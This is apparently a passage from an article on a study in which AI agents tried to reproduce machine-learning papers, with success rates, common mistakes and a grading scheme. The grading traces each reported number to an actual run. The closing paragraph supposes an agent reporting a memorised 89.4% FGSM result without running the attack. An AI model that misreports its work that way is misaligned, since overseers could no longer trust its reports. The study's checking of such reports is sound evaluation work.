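|---|---|---|
| Code, data and weights | Run or evaluate it | 41% |
| Code and data, no weights | Train the model first | 27% |
| No code | Write the method from the paper | 15% |

Across all four agents, 73 of 400 attempts succeeded. The agents used models from DeepSeek, Alibaba, MiniMax and Meta that were not the strongest available, so the figures don't show the limit of what AI agents can do. Salunkhe and colleagues cite an earlier effort by Raff, who reproduced 162 of 255 papers without using the original code. The two efforts covered different papers and followed different rules, but both left many results unconfirmed.

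Failed attempts used an average of 29% of their allowed computing time, so lack of time was rarely the obstacle. The most common mistake, in 63 of the 400 runs, was implementing the method without checking any part of it against the paper's numbers. DeepSec's FGSM implementation had the same problem, which a comparison with existing code would have exposed.

Salunkhe and colleagues had a separate language model check the agents' reports of success by tracing each number to the run that produced it. The model gave no credit for figures copied from the paper. Human graders also scored every run that started, and their verdicts on which results the agents had reproduced mostly matched the model's, with an F1 score of 0.82, where 1 would be full agreement. Tracing the numbers would be essential in a test on FGSM, because an agent could easily have learned the original 89.4% during training and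 report it without attacking any images.
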